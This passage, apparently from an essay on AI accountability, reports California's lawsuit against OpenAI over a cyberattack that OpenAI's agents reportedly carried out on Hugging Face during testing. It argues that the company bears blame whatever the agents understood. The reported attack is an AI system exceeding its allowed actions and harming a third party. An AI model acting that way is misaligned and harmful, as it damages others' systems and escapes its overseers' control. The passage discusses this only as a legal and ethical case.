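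California's case against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concerns far more capable systems. On 16 November 2026 the state sued over a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents had made in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to a hundred others not yet named as defendants, but the agents are not among them. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had sued the company "to hold it accountable", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

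In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

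If the state's allegations are true, OpenAI is to blame whether or not its agents are. Likewise, an officer who recklessly sent out Sparrow's aircraft would be no less reckless if the aircraft turned out to understand what it was doing. The state therefore doesn't need to prove anything about the agents' minds. It wants civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. Either could lead OpenAI to train its next models differently, and those models might behave better, but neither would punish the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
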